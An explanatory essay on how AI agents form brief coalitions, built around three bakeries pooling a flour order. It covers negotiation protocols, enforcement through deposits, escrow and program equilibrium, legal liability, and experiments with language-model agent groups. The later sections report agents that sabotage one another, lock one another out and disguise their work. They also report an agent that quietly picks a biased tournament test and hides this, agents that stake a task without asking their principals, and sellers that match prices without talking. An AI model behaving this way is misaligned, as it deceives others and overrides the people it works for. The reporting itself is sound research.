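Suppose Alder's agent has decided that it wants two partners. It could recruit them with the contract net protocol, which Smith designed in 1980. The agent that has work to hand out is the manager, and an agent that takes some on is a contractor. Any agent can play either role, and often plays both at once in different contracts. In the flour order, the messages would be as follows:

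| Message | Sender | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Task announcement | Alder's agent | Seeks partners for an order of 1,500 kilos. Only bakeries in town may reply. They must state their quantity and the saving they want by 9:05. |
| Bid | Birch's and Cedar's agents | Each offers to take 500 kilos for a saving of $50. |
| Award | Alder's agent | Accepts both bids and asks each bakery to set aside $450. |
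| Information | Any of the three | Passes on news during the work, such as a change in the delivery time. |
| Report | Birch's and Cedar's agents | Confirms first that the money is ready and later that the flour has arrived. |
| Termination | Alder's agent | Calls off the order if the mill runs out of flour. |

The conditions in the announcement keep unsuitable agents from replying. A manager can award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, without waiting for the deadline. If no agent bids, the manager can repeat the announcement and ask agents to reply immediately, even if only to explain why they aren't bidding. They may be busy, fail to meet the conditions, or rank the task too low. Alder's agent would then know whether to try again later, relax its conditions, or offer a larger share. When most agents are busy, the process can run in reverse, with Cedar's agent announcing that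 it is free to join an order.

Bids are binding in Smith's system, and an agent can have several open at once. If Birch's agent bids on both Alder's order and the hotel's, and both accept, Birch has agreed to buy 1,000 kilos when it needs 500. Smith's program put the second job in a queue, which is fine for computing tasks but not for flour that spoils. Agents could avoid the problem if they were allowed to refuse awards, but they would have to exchange more messages.

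*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) presents a modern version of the protocol, meant for personal assistants that run on language models. Its agents communicate through a message bus, a shared channel that delivers messages between them. The bus checks the format of each message first, so it can stop an offer that lacks a price but not one that makes a false claim. The agent that asks for offers follows one of three policies: under the loosest, it may close the round before a final response arrives; under the medium one, it accepts the first valid offer; and under the strictest, it waits for every offer.

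Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the system with 5, 9 and 12 agents. The average delays in the two-minute tests, in milliseconds, were:

| Policy | 5 agents | 9 agents | 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1–3 | 4–5 | 5–7 |
| Medium | 3–4 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Strictest | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Lorenzoni and colleagues conclude that stricter policies increase delay. The table supports this for five agents, but not for twelve. In two-hour tests with twelve agents, a round averaged 8.35 milliseconds under the medium policy and 6.00 under the strictest. Adding agents had a clearer effect than changing the policy. The delay did not grow over time, even in a twelve-hour test with 806 rounds.

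The agents in these tests were short Python scripts rather than language models, so the figures mostly measure the channel's speed. A language model may take several seconds to answer, so a policy of waiting for every offer would mean waiting for the slowest model. The short tests also provide little evidence about reaching agreement, because no agent in them accepted an offer under the loosest or strictest policy. Still, waiting for every offer would at least curb agents' tendency to take the first one.

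### Agreements among three or more

In the contract net protocol, every contract is between one manager and one contractor. Alder's agent therefore makes one contract with Birch and another with Cedar, but Birch and Cedar have no contract with each other. If Cedar drops out, the order saves only $60, and Alder is left with $10 after paying Birch the promised $50. The three bakeries could decide beforehand how to share such a loss if they all made a single agreement.

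Most current protocols also support only agreements between two parties. A2A lets one agent delegate a task to another. In LLM-X, an agent can send a request to many others at once, but it accepts or rejects each offer separately. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF proposes signed records of dealings between two organisations' agents, such as purchase orders, so that neither can later claim different terms. These records would suit Alder's dealings with the mill, but not an agreement among the three bakeries.

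Alder's agent could try to get around this by making its contracts with Birch and Cedar take effect only if both sign. But then Birch's agent has to rely on Alder's to report whether Cedar has signed. If Alder's agent gets a better offer in the meantime, it can say that Cedar refused and leave without appearing to break a promise.

*ERC-8001* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a standard for agreements among several parties on Ethereum, a blockchain that can hold shared records and programs. One agent posts a proposal, and each participant adds a signed acceptance that anyone can verify. The agreement can take effect only when all the required acceptances are in and none has expired. If the proposal lists all three bakeries, there is no deal unless all three accept, and anyone can check that they have without relying on Alder's word.

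The proposal is still under review. It does not cover voting rules, such as going ahead if any two of the three accept, and it makes deposits and reputation optional additions. It also starts from terms already written, so the agents must bargain over the $150 elsewhere before they sign.

### Acting and dissolving

Once the terms are settled and one agent places the order, A2A gives each task a state that both sides can follow. A task may be submitted, in progress, or waiting for information or a login, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. According to Ghumare, an agent can check the state repeatedly, keep a connection open, or leave an address for updates. Once a task has ended, any message to it produces an error, and further work needs a new task.

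A clear ending like this suits a ten-minute coalition, but some matters may remain unsettled when the task ends. If the flour turns out to be damp the next morning, someone has to complain to the mill and share out any refund. The bakeries could agree in advance that Alder will handle complaints for a week after the coalition ends.

Software agents that share a goal have formed and dissolved coalitions on a much larger scale. *Large-scale, Dynamic and Distributed Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints* (Capezzuto, Tarapore and Ramchurn, 2021) simulates problems such as disaster response, in which a few agents must complete many tasks before their deadlines. The agents repeatedly form and disband groups. The method handled up to 150 agents and 3,000 tasks, using about a tenth of the communication and computation of a leading alternative. But because these agents shared a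 goal, they could skip the bargaining that takes up much of the bakeries' ten minutes.

The bakeries' agents do not need to repeat the whole process the following week. In Smith's protocol, a manager that already knows which agent it wants can send an award directly, without an announcement or bids. The recipient can refuse and give a reason. If Alder's agent has kept the other agents' addresses, it can offer Birch and Cedar the same terms again and search the directory only if one of them refuses.

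## What makes a brief agreement hold

Agents that have agreed on terms may still gain by breaking them. Partners who expect to deal again can punish a broken promise later, but the members of a ten-minute coalition may never meet again.

Suppose the agents of two bakeries, Alder and Birch, have each collected flour quotes from different mills and agree to swap them at the same moment. If both send their quotes, each bakery saves $3 on its next purchase. If neither does, each saves $1. If only one sends, the other bakery gets to the cheapest flour first and saves $5, while the sender's bakery saves nothing.

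| | Birch's agent sends | Birch's agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent sends** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder's agent withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of an agreement that does not enforce itself. If Birch's agent sends its quotes, Alder saves $5 by withholding and $3 by sending. If Birch's agent withholds, Alder saves $1 by withholding and nothing by sending. Withholding is better for Alder either way, and the same is true for Birch, so in the only equilibrium both withhold and each bakery saves $1.

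### The threat of retaliation

If the two agents swap quotes every week, each can threaten to stop for good after a single breach. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar at the next meeting. An agent that always sends earns 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3 / (1 − d). An agent that withholds earns $5 once and $1 at every later meeting, or 5 + d / (1 − d). Sending is at least as good if d is 0.5 or more.

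This d has to include the chance of another meeting. If Alder and Birch have a 30% chance of dealing again, d is at most 0.3, however fast their agents are. In a one-off partnership, d is zero. The threat also fails if both agents know which meeting will be the last. They will withhold at that one, so they have nothing to lose by withholding at the one before, and so on back to the first.

Agents can reduce the danger by splitting one deal into many small exchanges. Alder's agent could send a single quote and wait for one in return before sending the next, so a cheat would gain only one quote. Small payments allow the same method for purchases. In *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, Weiss (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys data from a website piece by piece. Splitting the deal wouldn't help with a discount that depends on one large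 order.

### Deposits

Each agent could instead leave a deposit with a third party and lose it by withholding. With a deposit of D dollars, an agent whose partner sends gets 3 by sending and 5 − D by withholding. If its partner doesn't send, it gets 0 by sending and 1 − D by withholding. Any deposit above $2 therefore makes sending the better choice in both cases, even for strangers who will never meet again. The deposit also costs little when deals are short, since the same money could back 144 ten-minute deals in a day.

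The weak point is establishing who broke the agreement. If the third party catches only half of breaches, the average penalty is half the deposit, so the deposit has to exceed $4. If it also wrongly punishes one honest agent in ten, the deposit has to exceed $5. A list of quotes that leaves out the best one is harder to spot than a missing list. Paying the forfeited deposit to the victim compensates it but also gives it a reason to make false complaints.

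A deposit can also keep a coalition together. When Birch left the flour order for the hotel's, it gained $15 and cost Alder and Cedar $20 each. Any deposit above $15 would have kept Birch in. A $40 deposit, payable to the two partners if Birch left, would be better because it would cover their losses, and Birch would leave only if it gained more than they lost.

### Reputation and new names

Future partners can punish an agent for cheating if they know its reputation, but the agent can escape this if it can return under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that cooperation can survive when new names are free, but that newcomers then have to accept poor treatment until they have built up a record. Honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. An open market for agents would have many newcomers, so the harm could be large.

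Charging for names is an alternative. Suppose everyone in the quote-swapping game avoids known cheats but trusts any agent with a clean name. A cheat gains $2 today and has to buy a new name before its next deal. If a dollar at the next deal is worth 80 cents today, a name has to cost at least $2.50 to make cheating unprofitable. The fee works much like a nonrefundable deposit, and Friedman and Resnick noted that it keeps out people who expect to gain little from taking part. They also considered free names that nobody can replace.

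For AI agents, it makes more sense to attach the record of past conduct to the principal than to the agent. Alder, a bakery, can swap its agent's model overnight, and the old agent's record would then be a poor guide to the new one's conduct. Alder can't change its own name so easily, because it has a shop and regular customers.

Other agents therefore need a way to check whom an agent represents. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol in which each owner signs a certificate for its agent. The certificate lists what the agent may do, the most it may spend without approval, and when its authority ends. It proves that the holder of a particular digital key authorised the agent, but linking that key to a real bakery takes a further check. The protocol can also sign each deal with a new key, so outsiders can't connect one deal with another. This protects Alder's business secrets but makes it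 harder for strangers to find out whether Alder keeps its promises.

### Signed terms, escrow and payment

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. AESP prepares agreements for escrow but never holds the money. Once two agents agree, they both sign a record that lists the buyer, the seller, the item, the price, the delivery deadline and an arbitrator. Neither can change the terms afterwards without the other's signature. A separate escrow program can check both signatures before it accepts the money, and either side can file a dispute while the money is in escrow or after delivery.

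The signatures prove what the agents agreed to, but not that the flour arrived dry. Wang points to a 2019 design by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari in which the buyer and seller both put down deposits and need no trusted mediator. But that design is for digital goods, and a program can check a file far more easily than a sack of flour. AESP is also limited, like most current protocols, to recording agreements between two parties.

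AESP also restricts what an agent can sign. Its software checks each payment against the owner's rules, including a spending limit, a budget and a list of permitted recipients. Anything outside the rules goes to the owner, who by default has 30 minutes to respond. That is three times as long as the bakeries' coalition lasts. A deal with a stranger is especially likely to need approval because the stranger won't be on the list. Owners could loosen the rules to save time, but this would weaken their protection. Wang aims for the software to add less than 200 milliseconds to a transaction but has not yet reported any measurements.

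Payment is becoming easier. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, which gives every agent a credential and enforces spending limits set by the agent's owner. It supports payments of a fraction of a cent and guarantees settlement through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency). More than 30 companies, including Stripe, Coinbase and Cloudflare, were among its first supporters.

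With guaranteed settlement, the mill can rely on being paid by an unfamiliar agent. If each bakery pays the mill directly, Alder also avoids having to collect money from Birch and Cedar. But Mastercard did not announce an escrow service, and the settlement guarantee does not ensure that the bakeries get their flour. It also does not stop Birch's agent from leaving before it has authorised a payment.

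### Programs that read each other

Deposits and escrow require a third party, and reputation works only if agents expect future dealings. Software agents have another option, because one program can read another's code before either acts.

Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program receives the other's code as input. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

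The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. In the quote-swapping game, cooperating means sending and defecting means withholding. If both bakeries submit this program, each saves $3. If Alder submits anything else, Birch's program withholds and Alder saves at most $1. Neither bakery therefore gains by switching programs, even though they play only once. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to papers from 1984 and 1988, which predate Tennenholtz's work.

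Such cooperation is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. Two bakeries that bought their software from different suppliers could never cooperate this way. They could keep a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to examine each one in advance.

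*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that look at each other's behaviour instead of the exact wording of their code. One of these programs, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

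It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. It says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
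3. Each then cooperates, because that is how FairBot works. So if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. The proof system can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement, and both FairBots cooperate.

The two programs don't need the same code or even the same programming language. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn $5 instead of $3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against such programs. It cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

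Real programs can't search forever, but the result also holds when the search is limited to proofs of a certain length, if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) built a computer-checked version of this theory. They proved what their programs would do instead of running them, because a full search for proofs would take too much computation.

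A program can also simulate the other to see what it does, but if both do this, they go on simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability and otherwise copying what the other program does in the simulation. If that probability is 5%, the chain ends after 20 runs on average. A program that always defects gets $5 one time in 20 and $1 otherwise, or $1.20 on average, which is still less than it would get by cooperating. This is harder with three bakeries, because if every program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number can grow without limit.

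### Can language models use this?

A language model's code consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, and nobody can reliably predict from them how the model will behave in a negotiation. Two agents could still use the simplest test, which is to check whether they run on identical models. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, so they would have to compare those too. Alder's instructions probably contain the highest price it will pay, which it doesn't want Birch or the mill to see. Even if both the models and the instructions match, the two agents may behave differently.

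Partial information about the other agent may not be enough to make an agreement hold. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in fixed programs are those of the ordinary game, so both agents in the quote-swapping game would withhold their quotes. Testing an agent from outside has this weakness, because the agent could behave well in tests and cheat in the real deal. Tests deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from real deals. In simulations where programs had partial information about one another, cooperation generally rose with the amount of information.

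Language models could avoid the problem by writing short programs that make the decision for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models can understand and write such programs. Models read the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models probably do better, but an agent that misreads one program in eight would be risky to rely on in a one-off deal.

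Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match. In later matches they relied more on how the opponent had played before, and in the prisoner's dilemma the models often settled on simple rules of returning like for like. In a simulation of which types would spread through a population, both honest and deceptive populations were stable in that game. Each match lasted ten rounds, so the programs could also retaliate in later rounds. The results therefore don't show whether reading code is enough to make strangers cooperate in a single exchange.

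However readable a program is, showing it to Birch is no use if Alder's agent runs a different one. Someone has to guarantee that the agent will run the program it shows.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, wants to build tools for this. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) lists credible commitments among the things agents may do better than people. An agent might prove that it has deleted a secret or that it can no longer take certain actions. Alder's agent could then show its price limit to a partner for one calculation and be sure the partner would not keep it.

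ARIA plans to combine secure hardware with cryptography. Secure hardware can run a program in a protected part of a chip and confirm which program ran. This approach is practical now but offers weaker guarantees. Cryptography can prove that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it, but it is still too slow for many uses. ARIA therefore suggests using secure hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography when the stakes justify the delay or the computation is small.

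With the planned open-source tools, an agent would work out its principal's requirements, negotiate common rules with the other agents, choose or design a secure procedure, and report back in a way the principal can check. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million to teams working on the tools and the theory behind them. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes an earlier project on how language-model agents that don't trust each other could negotiate and enforce contracts.

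ARIA is also building an Arena in the UK as part of its nearly £50 million programme, and expects to open it in early 2027. Agents there will run small organisations that trade, make payments and sell real products, while rival teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. This should be a better test than a simulation with fixed attacks because the attackers can adapt.

ARIA believes it can make progress on coordination even with agents that are neither very capable nor well aligned with their principals. That seems right for the narrow task of making promises enforceable. But if an agent misunderstands its instructions and agrees to pay too much, an enforceable promise makes the mistake harder for its principal to undo. ARIA also acknowledges that agents with these tools could collude against people.

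### Whom an agent's promise binds

An AI agent is not a legal person. It owns nothing and no court can order it to pay, so its promises are enforceable only if they bind somebody else. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets software acting for two parties form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If Alder's agent orders flour within its instructions, Alder will normally owe the money.

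A tribunal may hold a company responsible for its agent's mistakes. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because the chatbot on its website had given the customer wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The outcome is less certain when an agent exceeds its authority. With human agents, courts often hold the principal to the deal if the principal gave the other side good reason to think the agent had permission. It isn't clear how far courts will apply this rule to a language model that ignored its instructions or obeyed a hidden command from the other side. A signed certificate with a spending limit, like the one in AESP, would at least show what the other side could have known about the agent's authority.

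Several companies may share the blame for a bad promise, because one may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third deployed it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the many-hands problem and argue that the European Union's AI Act does not adequately address it. Most of the Act's obligations apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, in areas such as justice and education, and an agent that buys flour is unlikely to qualify. The mill would therefore claim its money from the bakery under contract law, and the bakery could then try to recover its loss from the software's supplier.

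If Cedar fails to pay its share of the coalition's order, the mill may want the missing $450 from Alder and Birch. The agents should settle before they order whether each bakery owes only its own share or all three owe the full $1,350. Suing over $450 would rarely be worthwhile, so for deals this small the bakeries and the mill would have to rely mainly on deposits, escrow and reputation.

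## How language-model agents behave in groups

The bakeries' agents have to choose partners and make decisions as a group, but few experiments have let language-model agents do either. In the most direct test, Guo and colleagues ran 2,400 simulated episodes in which six agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 and two on Llama 3, all 2024 versions that newer models have long since replaced.

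In each round, the agents saw the current groups and said whether they would rather be in a different one. One agent could then move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, which Guo and colleagues counted as Nash-stable, or after 30 rounds. The result depended heavily on how they put the question:

| Prompt | Episodes that ended stable | Consistency when asked again | Questions answered correctly |
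|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

Under the structured prompt, each agent had to list the members' skills, look for gaps, estimate how well each group would do, and consider the effort needed to coordinate before choosing. The more consistent the agents' answers were, the more often the groups were stable, as Guo and colleagues' theory predicts. The stability rate was lower in larger populations, falling from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

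### What the 73% measures

The study's headline figure, which looks promising for short-lived coalitions, doesn't fit its own formula. A group's score is the average of its best member's ability in each of the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members share the score equally.

In the study's three-agent example, the first agent has skills of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40. Alone, it scores their average, 0.46, minus a coordination cost of 0.15, which is 0.31. The second agent scores 0.30 alone and the third 0.34. If the first two join, their best skills average 0.58, but the coordination cost rises to 0.37, leaving 0.21, or about 0.10 each. No pair gives a member more than 0.12, and a group of three gives each member 0.02, so no coalition should form. Side payments couldn't hold a pair together, because its whole score is less than either member would get alone.

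Each of the six agents in the experiment also scores highest alone, between 0.51 and 0.57, compared with at most 0.19 in a pair and less in any larger group. The only stable outcome is therefore for all six to stay alone. But the appendix reports an average of 2.8 groups per episode, with about two members each. All six can have ended up alone in at most 36% of episodes, because a higher share would push the average above 2.8. So at least half of the "stable" episodes ended in groups whose members would have scored higher alone.

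Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the models which group they preferred, so the 73.2% figure is the share of episodes in which the agents said they were content, whether or not the grouping benefited them. The prompt gave them the members' skill scores but not the coordination cost, which they had to guess. In one episode, a GPT-4 agent that would have scored 0.57 alone joined two others for a share of 0.04, reasoning that its mathematical skill would complement their factual knowledge.

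The agents' choices may have been reasonable, since groups formed with the structured prompt answered more questions correctly, and the formula may overstate the drawbacks of working together. But the test still differs greatly from the flour order, because the agents sent no messages, made no promises and couldn't offer a partner a larger share.

### Votes and alliances

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives with something to divide, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose which plan to offer, and all three voted on the offer. If it failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

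When three GPT-4.1 agents, each representing a group, could pass offers by majority vote, they passed 15 of 24. All 15 left some group worse off, because two agents could gain by outvoting the third. When all three had to agree, they passed only two offers, both of which helped every group, and most of the time they reached no deal.

In 60 further games, representatives run by another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, made no voting mistakes. They approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the representative of any group that would lose always voted no. The model was worse at choosing which offer to make. On average, half of the available plans helped all three groups, but the proposer chose such a plan in only 6 of the 60 games. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it chose one that helped everyone in 31 games, about as often as if it had picked at random. Ordinary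 software could count how many groups would gain from each possible split before Alder's agent proposed one.

Agents can also make alliances that last for several moves and then break them. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models playing the board game Diplomacy broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support an ally or join an attack. They more often kept promises to defend or stay neutral, which restricted them less. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, though, and *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) argues that success depends more on strategic planning than on how players deal with one another. It proposes a simpler conquest game in which players voluntarily form temporary teams.

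### Sharing a large project

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger groups, each made up of copies of a single Claude model. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer and shared a forum and a code repository with the others. Some groups had to organise themselves, some received a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. All the games were bad, and the way a group was organised made little difference.

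The model made a large difference to how the agents worked together:

- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files but rarely managed to combine their changes. Groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, and most of them went nowhere. The problem got worse as the groups grew.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files, so that they hardly worked together at all.
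- Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

A count of accepted changes would make the last two kinds of group look equally cooperative. Agents that avoid one another can do well when a job splits into separate parts, but the bakeries can't get the discount that way.

Working as a group can help agents even when they don't depend on one another. In another experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and discuss their findings on a forum. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 while processing 6.5 million. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with three for the separate agents, but around half of the group's finds were in code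 that the separate agents weren't told to search. Within the same code, the two methods were about equally efficient, though only 12 flaws were found by both. The agents in the group also built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw.

### Copies make the same choices

In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a working copy of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Several agents in several runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission" when asked to write short stories on any subject. When a group could build anything impressive, more than half of its members built one of the same two kinds of program, although they could have talked first. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all cheated at the same moment, which lowered everyone's earnings.

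Such sameness can hurt a negotiation. When Alder's and Birch's agents could each ask for $20 or $40 of a $60 saving, both stable outcomes had one agent asking for $20 and the other for $40. Two agents that always make the same choice can't reach either outcome. They both ask for $20 and leave $20 unclaimed, or they both ask for $40 and lose the deal. If they can also ask for $30, sameness helps, because both are likely to choose the even split.

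Language-model agents in groups can cause trouble for others. In one of Anthropic's tests, copies of the same model flooded a shared job queue with requests. In another, sellers matched each other's prices without exchanging messages.

### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose all three bakeries' agents know that a mill is cheap, but only Cedar's agent knows that the mill's last delivery was damp. The group will choose well only if Cedar's agent mentions the damp delivery and the others give it enough weight.

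Anthropic tested groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. All four agents had the facts that favoured the wrong option, but the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing the evidence rather than at understanding it.

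Human groups make the same mistake. They tend to discuss what everybody already knows, and a member who knows something different keeps quiet or gives up too soon.

Telling agents to trust the group less would not be a safe remedy, since they also have to tell which partners are unreliable. In another test, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so contradictions could expose the liar. When that scout lied often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. An agent that distrusts everyone might catch the liar but also dismiss Cedar's warning about damp flour. If the bakeries are rivals, Cedar's agent might gain by keeping the warning to itself.

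### Three agents with contradictory orders

Anthropic also studied what agents do when their instructions conflict. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, disguised their own and tried to lock one another out. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the conflict never ended.

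In a typical truce, the agents worked out that the others were following different instructions, removed their sabotage, apologised in written notes and asked a person to decide. But the 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, and Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents often locked the others out before making peace. In a ten-minute flour order, an agent that did this could cause damage before the truce.

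In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament. They agreed to test the program in each language and keep the fastest version. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but was likely to favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let this show. Rust won, and the losing agents handed over the program and gave up their assigned task.

This was a real agreement among agents with conflicting goals, and it was surely better than four hours of sabotage. The losers kept their word even though they had left no deposit and faced no obvious punishment. But their principals had asked for something else, and the agents staked the whole task on a contest without consulting them. If flour were scarce and the bakeries' agents held a tournament for it, Birch might learn only afterwards that its agent had lost a fair contest and bought no flour. A principal can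 reduce this risk by stating in advance what the agent may concede and when it must ask.

### A thousand agents and one choice

Agents can also end up agreeing without negotiating. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups that had to choose between two meaningless options. Each agent started with a random option. Then, one at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. They had no memory, exchanged no messages and received no reward, and the prompt did not tell them to agree.

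They tended to follow the majority anyway. An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives the rule. Let m be the share of the group that favours option A minus the share that favours B. The chance that an agent chooses A is then close to

½ × (1 + tanh(β × m)),

where tanh is a standard S-shaped curve and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. Suppose 60% favour A, so m = 0.2. With β = 0, the agent picks at random. With β = 1, it picks A 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3, it picks A 77% of the time, and the majority grows until nearly everyone has joined it. For complete agreement within a reasonable time, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

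For most models, β falls as the group gets larger, so each of these models stops reaching agreement beyond a certain group size. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. However, the evidence for the largest groups is limited to a single complete run with GPT-4 Turbo and, for Claude, a measurement of β that predicts agreement. All ten models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

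These agents formed a convention, a shared habit that each follows because the others do, rather than a coalition. They had no principals with separate interests, made no promises to one another, and had no gain to divide. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) reports De Marzo's comment that the results show only a basic ingredient of working together. A convention about when to post flour orders could help the bakeries' agents find one another, but they would still have to bargain over the $150.

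Conventions of this kind have appeared outside the laboratory too. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the traces that OpenAI's test agents left under 1,201 user names on a small public wiki, mostly in June 2026. The agents were taking a timed test, and those further ahead left questions and answers for those behind. Most were active for only a couple of hours and remembered nothing afterwards, yet they came to share page names, user names and abbreviations. A simple model in which each newcomer copies whatever it can see reproduced most of these patterns. Whoever wrote first on a page therefore strongly influenced everyone who came later. These agents helped one another, unlike those choosing between meaningless options, but they all worked for one company and had nothing to divide among themselves.

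### Would mixed groups behave the same way?

Most of these groups were copies of one model run by one operator. Agents in an open market will run on different models, have different instructions and work for different people. Anthropic expects them to vary more than its own test groups did, though still less than people would in the same situation.

Models may copy one another less when they come from different families. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave each of 12 models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. With no information about the peers, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. Labeling the peers as a different model family lowered this to 6.9%. Labeling them as the model's own family raised it to 16.4%, but that increase could be due to chance. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before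 answering. The labels were only text, so a dishonest agent could claim to belong to whichever family its target is most likely to copy.

One dissenter with the right answer helps people resist a wrong majority, but it did not help the models. Averaged over several kinds of group, they followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when a member of the other group gave the correct answer. If Cedar's agent ran on a different model from the other two, its warning about damp flour might make them more confident in the cheap mill.

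Mixing models doesn't necessarily make a group better at coordinating. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies a game in which each player submits a number without seeing the others' numbers, and the total has to match a hidden target. If the total is 30 too low and each of three players adds 30, it ends up 60 too high. People learn to make smaller changes, and in larger groups some keep the same number. The models, which included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, kept overreacting. When players were told the exact size of the error, people in groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds on average, while mixed groups of models needed 13.8 of the 15 allowed. Mixed groups of four or more never succeeded with that feedback. These models are old, but the result shows that different models can all make the same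 mistake.

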